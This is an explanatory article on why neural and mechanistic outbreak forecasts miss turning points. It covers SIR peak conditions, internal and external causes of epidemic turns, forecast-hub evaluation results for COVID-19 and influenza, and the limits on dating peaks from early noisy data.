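# Why neural forecasts of outbreaks miss turning points, and whether physics-based losses help

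## What makes an outbreak curve turn?

Epidemic forecasts predict how many people an infectious disease will affect over the coming days or weeks. Health agencies use them to plan hospital capacity and to time public measures. The forecasts are based on the outbreak curve, a count of cases, hospital admissions or deaths plotted against time. A turning point, or trend reversal, is the time at which the curve changes from rising to falling (a peak) or from falling to rising (a trough).

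Many forecasters now use neural networks, which learn patterns from past data and do not need a built-in model of how infection spreads. These networks often predict that a rising curve will keep rising, so they miss the week it turns. One proposed remedy is a physics-based loss, which penalises the network during training for breaking a known law of epidemic spread. This penalty can add information about a turn only if the law includes the cause of that turn, and outbreaks turn for several different reasons.

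### Incidence and prevalence

Incidence is the number of new infections per unit of time, and prevalence is the number of people infected at a given time. The two curves peak at different times. *Estimating COVID-19 incidence and prevalence using lateral flow tests* (Fyles, Mellor and colleagues, 2026) uses a winter survey in England and Scotland to estimate that new infections peaked on 17 December 2023, at 498 per 100,000 people per day. Prevalence peaked five days later, at 4.54% of the population.

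Prevalence lags behind new infections because it accumulates them. If everyone stays infectious for the same number of days, prevalence is the sum of new infections over that many past days, a limiting case that Tverskoi, Gothard and Rempala (2026) work out in *Approximating Peak Prevalence in Multistage SIR Epidemics*. This sum keeps growing for a while after daily new infections start to fall.

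Most surveillance systems record something close to incidence, and few countries pay for the random testing needed to measure prevalence. *Mapping Incidence and Prevalence Peak Data for SIR Forecasting Applications* (Murph, Gibson and colleagues, 2024) revises an earlier forecasting model that had treated incidence data as prevalence, and shows that this biases the estimated rates of transmission and recovery.

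### The SIR equations

A mechanistic model is a model built from equations for how infection spreads. The simplest in common use is the SIR model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. It divides a closed population into susceptible (S), infectious (I) and removed (R) people, where removal means recovery with lasting immunity, or death. With all three written as fractions of the population, the equations are:

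dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. The recovery rate γ is the fraction of infectious people who stop being infectious per day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. Incidence is βSI, the rate at which people move from S to I, and prevalence is I.

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. One case infects β people per day for 1/γ days, so R0 = β/γ (Huang and Morris, 2025, *Infectious Disease Modeling*). The effective reproduction number, Rt, is the same average at time t, when some contacts are with people who are already immune. In the SIR model, Rt = R0 × S. This is the "instantaneous" Rt, which describes transmission on a given date. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective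 reproductive number, Rt* distinguishes it from the "case" Rt, which follows a group of people who were infected or developed symptoms on the same date.

### Where the two peaks fall

Prevalence stops rising when dI/dt is zero. Factoring the second equation gives dI/dt = (βS − γ)I, which is zero when

S = γ/β = 1/R0.

At that moment Rt is exactly 1, so each case causes one new case on average. Tverskoi and colleagues caution that this simple threshold applies to the standard model, in which the chance of recovering on a given day does not depend on how long a person has been ill. The threshold generally does not hold in models with more realistic infectious periods.

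For the incidence peak, differentiate βSI with the product rule and substitute the first two equations. The result is βSI × [β(S − I) − γ], which is zero when

S − I = γ/β.

Since I is positive, S is above γ/β at the incidence peak. S only falls, so incidence must peak before prevalence. Multiplying through by R0 gives Rt = 1 + R0 × I, which is above 1. Faris (2021) derives both conditions using only calculus in *The SIR model of an epidemic*. The familiar rule that an outbreak peaks when Rt reaches 1 therefore applies to prevalence, while new infections, which most forecasters predict, peak earlier.

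With β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 per day, an infection lasts five days on average and R0 = 2. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so prevalence grows at β − γ = 0.2 per day and doubles about every three and a half days. Dividing the second SIR equation by the first and integrating gives I = 1 − S + (1/R0) ln S, which relates prevalence to the susceptible fraction throughout the outbreak.

| Moment | Susceptible | Infectious | New infections per day | Rt |
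|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nearly 100% | near 0 | near 0 | 2.0 |
| Incidence peak | 64% | 13.7% | 3.5% | 1.27 |
| Prevalence peak | 50% | 15.3% | 3.1% | 1.0 |
| End | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The two peaks are about four days apart. By the second peak, incidence has already fallen by an eighth, but another 30% of the population will catch the disease before the outbreak ends.

The same curve shows little early sign of its turn. Eighteen days before the incidence peak, 1% of the population is infectious and prevalence is growing at 0.19 per day, down from 0.20 at the start. Only that small slowing distinguishes the curve from exponential growth, and if the counts are noisy, the early data may not determine the peak at all.

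### Turns from inside and outside the equations

In the worked example, nobody intervened and no rate changed. The curve turned because too few susceptible people were left. This is an internal turn, meaning that the equations include its cause. An external turn happens when something the equations leave out, such as a lockdown, changes the rates. If the transmission rate β varies over time, Rt becomes β(t)S/γ, and a fall in β can bring Rt below 1 while S has hardly changed.

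England's first COVID-19 wave turned for an external reason. The government announced a national lockdown on 23 March 2020. In *SARS-CoV-2 antibody prevalence in England following the first peak of the pandemic*, Ward, Atchison and colleagues (2021) tested over 100,000 adults and reconstructed the wave from the dates when those with antibodies had fallen ill. It peaked in the first week of April. By mid-July only 6.0% of adults in England, and 13.0% in London, had antibodies. For depletion alone to turn a curve after 6% of people have caught the disease, R0 would have to be about 1.06, and such an outbreak would grow very slowly. Some infected people never develop detectable antibodies or lose them within months, so the true share infected was somewhat higher, but no plausible correction would raise it enough for depletion alone to explain the turn.

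Infections in London then fell quickly. *SARS-CoV-2 infection in London, England* (Edelstein, Obi and colleagues, 2020) found that 2.2% of a community sample was infected in early April and 0.2% in early May, though with about a thousand participants, both figures have wide margins of error. Neither survey can show how much of the fall was due to the legal order and how much to what people would have done anyway.

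Voluntary behaviour is the hardest cause to classify. In *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) added one factor to an SIR-type model: people cut their contacts as daily deaths rise. In their simulations, infections peaked while most of the population was still susceptible, then settled onto a plateau because people relaxed as deaths fell, which pushed deaths back up. A delay between infection and death turned the plateau into repeated waves. The model only partly matched the data. In most of the 17 US states they examined, mobility began to recover before deaths had peaked, which cannot happen in the simple model. To reproduce this pattern, they had to add fatigue and lasting habits such as mask-wearing.

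Whether a turn is external thus depends on the model's equations, since a turn that is external to the plain SIR model is internal to one that includes the behavioural response. Even when a model includes that response, the data may not be enough to estimate it. Barboza, Pasquier and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence*, fitted four SIR variants to New York City's weekly cases from June to December 2020. Restarting the model at each of three waves, with nearly the whole population susceptible again, cut the typical error by 48.6% compared with a single unbroken SIR curve. Adding a delayed behavioural response cut it by a further 23.4%. But high transmission with an early public reaction fitted the counts about as well as lower transmission with a later one. The study fitted known data and made no forecasts.

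Omori, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility*, tried to estimate how much different factors contributed to falls in Rt across seven regions in 2020. In their model, official policy accounts for most of the first fall in New York and England. The public's response to case reports is the main cause of the later declines in Tokyo, Florida, Victoria and Hong Kong, with gradual depletion of susceptibles also contributing. These shares depend on the model. They acknowledge that the delays in policy and behaviour are hard to tell apart because both follow case numbers.

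Season can also turn a curve, by changing how well a virus survives or how much time people spend indoors together, but it does not reliably predict when the turn will come. In a model by Omori and colleagues, drier winter air raised Rt by a factor of 1.3 in Hong Kong and Qatar, so the model predicted a resurgence, but reported cases there stayed level or kept falling. The researchers suspect this was because of contact tracing and quarantine, which the model did not include.

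Waning immunity returns people to the susceptible group. The plain SIR model has no such flow, so S only falls. With constant rates, Rt therefore stays below 1 once it has dropped below 1, and the model can produce at most one peak and no trough. The SIRS model adds a term that moves people from R back to S, so infections can rise again without any external change.

New variants act on an outbreak from outside, by raising β or escaping existing immunity. A new variant may have added to the growth in COVID-19 cases in New Zealand's 2025 season, according to *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026). Influenza admissions in the same season peaked twice, in late June and mid-September, but a single SIR curve has only one peak. Even with good data, it is difficult to tell what caused a change in the curve. Fyles and colleagues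 had a purpose-built survey of the December 2023 wave and still could not separate the effect of the JN.1 variant from that of the usual seasonal mixing.

Finally, the curve of reported cases can turn when infections do not. Confirmed cases in Bangladesh peaked in early July 2020, just as a new charge for tests reduced testing. *Evaluating COVID-19 reporting data in the context of testing strategies* points out that the share of tests that came back positive did not change, so the fall in cases was not evidence that the outbreak was shrinking. The positive share was also a rough measure, because only people with symptoms qualified for a test. A model fitted to case counts with no term for testing can fit such a dip only by changing its other parameters, and Barboza and colleagues warn that this would happen with their model.

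### How a neural forecaster learns

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one as a forecaster, a developer cuts past data into overlapping pieces. Each piece has an input window, say eight weeks of counts, and a target, say the four weeks that followed. The network turns the input into a prediction, and a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the target, usually as the mean of the squared errors. An optimisation routine then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers vary this procedure. For example, Su, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, count errors near the end of the observed data more heavily, so that the fit is tightest where the forecast begins.

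A loss of this kind measures how closely the forecast matches the observed numbers, with no terms for susceptible people or transmission. Unless the developer adds the equations to the loss, the model has to learn why curves turn from the training examples.

A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it predicts, usually one to four weeks. To imitate real use, researchers give the model only the data up to a certain week, score its predictions, move forward a week and repeat. Rama, Li and colleagues (2026) follow this procedure in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*. They divide each error score by that of a last-value baseline, which predicts that the latest observed value will persist. A ratio below 1 means the forecast had a lower error score than the baseline.

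The last-value baseline is hard to beat at a peak. At the incidence peak of the worked example, 3.5% of the population catches the disease per day, up from 2.3% a week before. A trend forecast that extends this growth rate gives 5.3% a week later, while the last-value baseline gives 3.5%. The true figure is 2.5%, so the trend forecast's error is nearly three times as large. Early in the rise, the trend forecast is more accurate.

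Most outbreak forecasts are probabilistic and give a median and several intervals, such as a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. The standard score for them is the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) describe in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. The penalty for each interval is its width plus, if the outcome falls outside, 2/α times the distance of the miss, where α is the chance of a miss that the forecaster allowed. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the multiplier is 10. If 700 cases occur, an 80% interval of 900 to 1,100 scores 2,200 (200 for width and 2,000 for the miss), while a wider interval of 600 to 1,200 scores only 600. The WIS multiplies each interval's penalty by α/2, adds half the absolute error of the median, and averages. Lower scores are better. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*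 explains how the total splits into parts for width, overprediction and underprediction. A forecast that keeps rising after cases peak is penalized under overprediction.

Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside a forecast's interval. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain about 90% of them. Coverage, like an average WIS, pools all the weeks of an outbreak, so a forecaster can reach exactly 90% coverage over a 30-week wave even if the intervals miss the three weeks around the peak.

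## How well have real forecasts done at turning points?

Forecasters of every kind, including those who use mechanistic models, have missed turning points. Most of the evidence comes from two American projects, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub and the influenza forecasting challenge FluSight, which collected forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. Both projects combine the submitted forecasts into one, called an ensemble. The ensembles have scored well on average but have done poorly when the epidemic curve changed quickly.

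### Measuring skill at a turn

A forecast can have a low average error and still miss the peak. Suppose weekly cases start at 50, double each week to a peak of 800, and then halve each week. The table compares a trend forecast, which extends the latest weekly growth rate, with the last-value baseline.

| Week | Cases | Trend forecast | Trend error | Baseline forecast | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
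| 3 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 (peak) | 800 | 800 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 6 | 400 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 800 | 400 |
| 7 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 9 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Average | | | 171 | | 207 |

The trend forecast's average error is 17% lower than the baseline's, and it gets the direction of change right in six weeks out of seven. But in the week after the peak, it predicts 1,600 cases when there are 400, an error three times the baseline's.

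Peak week error is the difference between the forecast and actual dates of a peak, and peak height error is the difference between its forecast and actual size. *Validation framework for epidemiological models with application to COVID-19 models* (Dautel, Agyingi and Pathmanathan, 2023) applied both measures to four models of US COVID-19 deaths. Three to six weeks before a peak, the most accurate model predicted its date to within about 15 days. Errors in height were generally around 50%.

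These measures only work if the forecast extends past the peak, because a four-week forecast that rises throughout has no peak to score. A peak is also easier to date one week ahead than two months ahead, so *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model* (2026) reports the date error together with the days of notice, for children's infections at four hospitals in Santiago, Chile. Its model, which combines SIR equations with data from past seasons, could predict the date of the peak well in advance. It predicted the height reliably only later, after it had detected the epidemic's acceleration and then its inflection, the point at which growth begins to slow.

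Researchers can also check whether a forecast predicted the right direction of change, or score the weeks of growth, peak, decline and trough separately. But Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* that scoring only the turns can reward models that regularly predict extreme changes, even when most of those changes never happen. In the example above, a forecaster who predicted a halving every week would have no error in week 6, but would have missed the entire rise.

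### COVID-19 cases in the United States

The Forecast Hub began in April 2020. Each week, teams from universities, companies and government submitted forecasts for the next four weeks, and the Hub used their median as its ensemble forecast. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the result.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) scored 9.7 million case forecasts that 24 teams submitted from 26 models between July 2020 and December 2021. At the state level, only seven of 22 teams' models had a better average weighted interval score (WIS) than the last-value baseline.

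To see how the scores varied over a wave, they used published estimates of Rt to assign each week in each state to a phase. A week was "increasing" if Rt was at least 90% likely to be above 1, and "decreasing" if it was at least 90% likely to be below 1. Weeks between an increasing and a decreasing phase were "peak" weeks, and those between a decreasing and an increasing phase were "nadir" weeks, or troughs.

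During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% prediction intervals contained the observed case count less than half the time. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts had coverage this low. Teams generally predicted too few cases during growth and too many during decline, so their forecasts lagged behind the actual trend. When national cases fell sharply in January 2021, the ensemble's 95% interval contained the observed count only for forecasts made one week ahead.

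Most models scored better in peak weeks than in weeks of growth or decline. Even a flat forecast does fairly well near the top of a wave, so these scores do not mean that the models predicted the peak. The errors from missing the turn appear once cases are falling.

Lopez and colleagues also classed forecasts by direction, counting one as increasing if the lower end of its 50% interval was above the latest observed count, which implies at least a 75% chance of a rise. Such forecasts were more common for peak weeks than for any other phase, and they interpret this as predicting further growth instead of a peak. But many of these forecasts probably had the direction right, because cases in a peak week are usually higher than they were two or three weeks earlier, when the teams made their forecasts. Most teams predicted too few cases for peak weeks. Overprediction during the decline is better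 evidence that forecasts missed turns.

Faulty data do not explain these results. Lopez and colleagues repeated the analysis without weeks whose counts had later changed, and then without unusual counts, and found much the same pattern.

Forecasters in Europe had similar difficulties. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that forecast intervals were generally too narrow in autumn 2020. Some models beat a simple baseline for cases, but only at shorter horizons. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts for 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. Its ensemble became less accurate at longer horizons for cases, but not for deaths.

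### Why deaths were easier, and why the Hub dropped longer case forecasts

Deaths follow cases by several weeks, so forecasters can often see cases peak before deaths do. Nearly all the death models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated used case data. Between April 2020 and October 2021, the WIS of the Hub's ensemble was 39% lower than the baseline's, and 18 of the 28 models they compared, including the ensemble, beat the baseline.

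Even with this advantage, the forecasts were biased around turns. Cramer and colleagues examined states with fast-moving waves: the South and Southwest in summer 2020, the upper Midwest in late autumn 2020, Michigan's Alpha wave in spring 2021, and the Delta wave that summer. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and this bias was worse four weeks ahead than one week ahead. In North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan, coverage reached 95%, but only because the intervals were very wide.

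The Hub's leaders decided that the longer-range case forecasts were too unreliable to publish. On 6 September 2021 they cut the official ensemble's case forecasts from four weeks ahead to two, and on 27 September to one. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues explained the decision in *On the predictability of COVID-19* (2021). They had set no criterion in advance, but settled on an informal rule that coverage of the 95% intervals should never stay below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. Almost all the forecasts they dropped had broken this rule. The Hub kept producing the longer-range forecasts for research.

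Reich and colleagues found that adding signals from digital surveillance made case forecasts modestly more accurate, but mostly while cases were stable. The improvement often disappeared when cases rose quickly. In December 2021, as Omicron spread, the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most locations at every horizon.

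A later correction to the Hub's ensemble suggests that some of the error near peaks was avoidable. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) describes "epimodulation", which estimates from recent data when a peak is likely and adjusts an existing forecast accordingly. It improved the performance of ensemble forecasts from June 2021 to May 2023 by 5–20%, so most of the error remained.

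### Influenza

The CDC has run FluSight since the 2013–14 season. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, reviewed the seasons from 2014–15 to 2024–25, except 2020–21. The FluSight ensemble ranked among the best forecasts in all ten. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate.

These comparisons are of whole seasons, but coverage can vary widely from week to week within a season. In 2022–23, US hospital admissions for influenza rose to 26,600 a week in early December and fell to 3,000 by the end of January. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found that the ensemble's average WIS that season was 23% lower than the baseline's, but in its worst week its 95% intervals contained only 29% of outcomes one week ahead. Four weeks ahead, the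 lowest coverage was 15%. The one-week low came in late November, while admissions were rising, and the four-week forecasts had their largest errors for the week of 3 December, close to the peak.

The following season, the ensemble beat 27 of the 28 models in CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. Coverage was lowest for the week ending 30 December 2023, the week of the national peak. The ensemble's 50% interval missed both the rise in November and the fall in January. A 50% interval should miss half the time, so those two misses are weak evidence by themselves, but they came when the trend was changing.

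The 2024–25 season had several peaks and rapid changes. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, report that the baseline's national WIS was 78% higher than the ensemble's, compared with 43% and 36% in the two seasons before. The baseline repeats the last value, so it gets worse whenever counts change quickly, and the larger gap does not show that the ensemble predicted the turns. They also tested ensembles that gave more weight to models with good recent scores. The best of these used only the previous two weeks of scores and had a national WIS 20% lower than the standard ensemble's. It was also closer to the true figures during the rise in January and February, when the standard ensemble's predictions were lower. According to the *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon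 University, most individual influenza models had 95% intervals that were too narrow that season.

CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* compares scenarios from August 2025 with what happened. The scenarios put the winter COVID-19 peak at about 10 January 2026, within a week of the actual date, but overestimated its height. The predicted date also matched the timing of earlier winter peaks, so it could have come from past seasons alone. Past seasons are a less reliable guide in an unusual year. That winter, hospitalisations for RSV, another respiratory virus, peaked in late February instead of the usual December or January.

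A turn can be hard to recognise even as it happens. In New Zealand's 2025 season, real-time estimates of the current trend in influenza and RSV hospitalisations differed most from the end-of-season estimates near the peaks, where the real-time estimates suggested that activity was still increasing. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* also reports that some 28-day forecasts were worse near the peak, but others were not, possibly because the peaks were gradual.

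### Neural networks compared with other models

Hines and colleagues found that no type of model consistently did best. Until 2019–20, FluSight teams predicted the rate of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, and statistical models generally beat both mechanistic and machine learning models. In later seasons, teams predicted hospital admissions, and there was no consistent difference between the three types.

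These categories are too broad to isolate neural networks. For the 2023–24 evaluation, the CDC sorted models mainly by keywords in the teams' descriptions. Its "AI/ML" label covered neural networks, models described as Bayesian, and random forests, which average many decision trees. A model could have more than one label.

In the comparison of death forecasts by Cramer and colleagues, a neural network called GT-DeepCOVID had a WIS 25% lower than the baseline's. Two mechanistic models, UMass-MechBayes and Karlen-pypm, did better, at 37% and 36% lower. DeepGLEAM, which used a neural network to correct the forecasts of a mechanistic model called GLEAM, had a WIS 17% below the baseline's, while GLEAM's own entry was 23% below. However, DeepGLEAM had better coverage. Its 95% intervals contained 91% of outcomes, compared with 71% for GLEAM.

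Machine learning did better on cases. LNQ-ens1, a combination of three machine learning models, was the most accurate entry by most of Lopez and colleagues' measures. Its 95% intervals contained close to 95% of the observed values in every phase. But its team chose by hand each week how much weight to give each model, and stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether LNQ-ens1's success came from the models, the data or the team's judgement.

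Forecasts based on epidemic equations could also go wrong at turning points. Reich and colleagues note that Karlen-pypm predicted rises in cases fairly accurately, partly because it used data on new variants, but often predicted far too many cases near the peak. They do not identify the cause, but a model would overshoot like this if transmission fell for a reason it left out, such as a change in behaviour. Only three of the 26 case models assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period, and only one of those, CU-select, beat the baseline at both national and state level.

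Mechanistic models may have more of an advantage at longer horizons. Dautel and colleagues describe a study by Rahmandad and colleagues of 61 models that forecast US deaths. Compartmental models (the family that includes SIR) did best at both short and long horizons if they reset their estimates of the epidemic's current state to match new data. Non-mechanistic models beat the other compartmental models over the first few weeks but did worse than them after four or five weeks. *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics* also reports an advantage for mechanistic models in Hong Kong, where versions of the SIRS model updated with new data beat a standard statistical model for seasonal data at horizons of one to four weeks.

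None of these comparisons shows whether neural networks miss turns more often than other models. Lopez and colleagues scored every team by phase, but could not link differences in scores to model type because teams described their methods only briefly, changed them over time and submitted forecasts for different weeks. They recommend ablation tests, in which researchers remove one feature of a model at a time and rerun it on the same past data.

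## Does the early part of a curve contain enough to date its peak?

The early part of an outbreak's curve usually does not contain enough information to date its peak. While almost everyone is still susceptible, case counts show the outbreak's starting level and growth rate, and many different peaks are compatible with both. This limit comes from the data, so it applies to mechanistic models as much as to neural networks.

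### What early growth reveals

Early in an SIR outbreak, prevalence grows at a rate close to β − γ. The earlier worked example, with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, grew at 0.2 per day and peaked at 15% of the population. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, early growth is the same, but R0 is 3 instead of 2 and prevalence peaks at 30%. Early incidence is β times prevalence, so the two incidence curves also start at different levels, but a different number of initial cases would have the same effect. Clum (2020), in *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections*, makes the same point about R0 and expects noise to hide any further signal in the early counts.

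Forecasters also have to estimate the effective population, the number of people an outbreak can reach. Prior immunity or limited contact between groups can make it much smaller than the census figure. *Analysis of individual-level data from 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak* estimates that the effective population of that outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was about 16,000, far below what demographic data would suggest. That estimate used data from the whole outbreak, which a forecaster would not have had at the time.

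The table shows two SIR outbreaks that differ only in effective population. Both start with 10 infectious people and have β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2.

| Day | Infectious people, population 100,000 | Infectious people, population 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 74 | 74 |
| 20 | 535 | 545 |
| 28 | 2,440 | 2,680 |
| 45 | 15,300 (peak) | 60,000 |
| 57 | 8,300 | 153,000 (peak) |

The larger outbreak peaks ten times higher and about 11.5 days later. Both outbreaks follow the same curve as fractions of the population, but 10 infected people are one-tenth the share in the larger population. At a growth rate of 0.2 per day, prevalence takes ln(10)/0.2 = 11.5 days to grow tenfold and make up the difference.

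By day 28, 5% of the smaller population has caught the disease, and the peak is 17 days away. Prevalence is now growing at βS − γ = 0.4 × 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.18 per day, down from 0.20 at the start. In the larger population, growth is still just under 0.20. At these rates, the count multiplies by 3.5 over a week in the smaller population and by 4.1 in the larger. If the share of infections reported fell by 13% during that week, the larger outbreak would appear to be slowing as much as the smaller one.

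### Fitting the equations to noisy data

Noise makes these small differences hard to detect. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an outbreak in a population of 10 million with an R0 of 3. They added random noise to the daily infections 1,000 times and fitted the SIR model to each version, using data up to about the peak. The estimates of β and γ lay along a line where β − γ hardly changed, while the estimates of R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. For illustration, they chose a large noise level, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 infections a day, or roughly a tenth of peak incidence. But their mathematical analysis shows that pairs of β and γ along this line are the hardest to tell apart at any noise level.

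A forecaster can be unsure of R0 and still date the peak fairly well. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne tested this with a Bayesian analysis in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023). Such an analysis starts with a range of plausible values and updates their probabilities as data arrive. In a simulated outbreak with little noise, the true date and height of the peak were over 20 times more probable by the time the outbreak peaked than before the analysis began. The data were much less informative about R0. But much of the information about the peak arrived as infections were levelling off, which is late for a forecast. Testing more often before the peak, with 40 observations instead of 10, added little.

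Keeling and Dyson (2024), in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak*, a study of England's Omicron wave, give a formula for what is missing. If r is the early growth rate, ρ the average infectious period and S0 the share of people susceptible at the start, then

peak prevalence = S0 × [rρ − ln(1 + rρ)] / (1 + rρ).

Early case counts give only the growth rate, r. With r fixed at 0.2 per day, doubling the infectious period from five days to ten roughly doubles the peak number of people infected at once, and halving the susceptible share of the population halves it.

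They also fitted an SIR model to simulated hospital admissions that grew at 0.2 per day and peaked on day 50. In a population of one million, fits to the first 40 days of data recovered only the growth rate and could not predict later admissions. In a population of 100,000, where chance has more influence, predictions became accurate only close to the peak.

Before then, the predicted height depended largely on the modellers' assumptions. When Keeling and Dyson fixed the growth rate at its true value and drew the other parameters from their starting assumptions, the median predicted peak was 233% of the true one. When they corrected the average of the assumed share of infections that lead to hospital admission, the median fell to 48%.

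Even a forecaster who knew every parameter would face some uncertainty, because chance affects how many people each case infects. Drake calculated how much chance affects the final size of outbreaks with R0 below 1 in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* (2005). The standard deviation of the final size exceeds the mean unless infectious people are removed at least 2.41 times as fast as they infect others. Chance matters most when there are few cases. In a large epidemic, it mainly affects how long the first cases take to grow into a steady rise, which moves the whole curve earlier or later.

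### Under-reporting

Surveillance systems miss many infections. If they record a constant share, reported cases grow at the same rate as infections. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* shows that early growth therefore does not reveal the share. The share still affects the date of the peak. For the same reported counts, 10% reporting means ten times as many infections as full reporting, so the outbreak runs short of susceptible people sooner. At a growth rate of 0.2 per day, it peaks 11.5 days earlier.

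The shift is larger when growth is slower. In *Prediction of the Epidemic Peak of Coronavirus Disease in Japan, 2020*, Kuniya predicted a peak on 10 August if surveillance identified 10% of infections, and on 12 July if it identified 1%.

Prior immunity adds another unknown. *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* (Bergström, Favero and Britton, 2026) proves that reported cases alone are not enough to determine the transmission rate, the share of infections reported and the share of people already immune separately, even with perfect data from the whole outbreak. Its conditions imply that an R0 of 1.9 with 30% immune and 40% reported gives exactly the same reported curve as an R0 of 1.33 with nobody immune and 28% reported.

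These two curves also peak on the same day, so this ambiguity hides R0 but not the date of the peak. A forecaster can date the peak without knowing the share reported and the share immune separately. Besides the growth rate and the infectious period, the forecaster needs the number of cases the system would record if every susceptible person caught the disease. Early counts do not reveal this number, but a survey can help to estimate it. When Bergström and colleagues added a simulated immunity survey of 1,000 people to the reported cases, they recovered R0 to within about 5% in a typical run, though they used data from the whole outbreak.

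### Forecasts made shortly before real peaks

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied Spain's first COVID-19 wave using an SIR model with an added confined group. Susceptible people enter confinement at one rate and leave at another, and they cannot catch the disease while confined. Confinement stops the outbreak only if R0 times the share of susceptible people who remain unconfined in the long run is below 1. Above that threshold, growth slows for a while and then continues exponentially at a lower rate. Growth slows in both cases, so a slowdown does not prove that a peak is coming.

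Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data from 1 to 29 March 2020. The fit matched the past well, but gave only a 26% probability that confinement would produce a peak and a 74% probability that it would only slow the spread. Active cases peaked around 18 April. However, Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, and Castro and colleagues think this may have helped to produce the peak. The peak therefore doesn't show that the 26% was wrong.

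The end of the wave was also hard to date. With data up to 9 May, three weeks after the peak, the predicted dates for active cases falling below 1,000 spanned about three months, centred on the end of October. Some quantities are easier to predict once the peak has passed. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, Zhao, Musa and colleagues (2019) could estimate the total number of cases in Zika outbreaks in eight Brazilian states reasonably well shortly after the turning point.

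Castro and colleagues argue that better data would not remove the uncertainty, since it persisted when they fitted the model to simulated data without errors. This claim is probably too strong, because a noise-free SIR curve does in principle determine β and γ, and their fitting method still allowed for errors in the simulated data. But real counts always contain errors, so the uncertainty remains in practice.

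Reis, Oliveira and colleagues (2021), in *The Quixotic Task of Forecasting Peaks of COVID-19*, tested forecasts even closer to the peak. They used an SIR model with a separate group for deaths and a transmission rate that could change once during the fitted period, and applied it to Austria, Germany, South Korea and Italy. Away from peaks, its forecasts stayed accurate for 20 to 30 days. When they fitted it to data ending either 10 or 5 days before each country's peak in active cases, it predicted too many cases and missed the peak by more than a month.

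To find the cause, they extended the data a few days at a time and watched how the estimated transmission rate changed. Transmission fell sharply near the peak, but the estimate of that fall settled only once the data extended 10 days past the peak in Austria and 15 days in Italy. People take several days to develop symptoms, and testing and reporting add to the delay, so a fall in transmission shows up late in the counts.

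The model could produce a peak at the right time if it was given a future fall in transmission. Reis and colleagues reran it assuming that transmission was cut to 10% or 5% of its initial level within one or two weeks. The largest cuts produced peaks closest to the real ones. The researchers chose these cuts when the outcome was already known, so the results show what information the forecasts lacked, but they don't show that anyone could have had it in time.

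### A peak that two teams foresaw

In spring 2021, two teams had such information. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022) evaluated real-time forecasts from 15 models. Poland's third wave peaked in the week ending 3 April. Around the peak, most models and the ensemble predicted that cases would keep rising. Two models from Poland-based teams, MOCOS-agent1 and ICM-agentModel, correctly predicted a fall. Both are agent-based models, which simulate individual people and the contacts between them.

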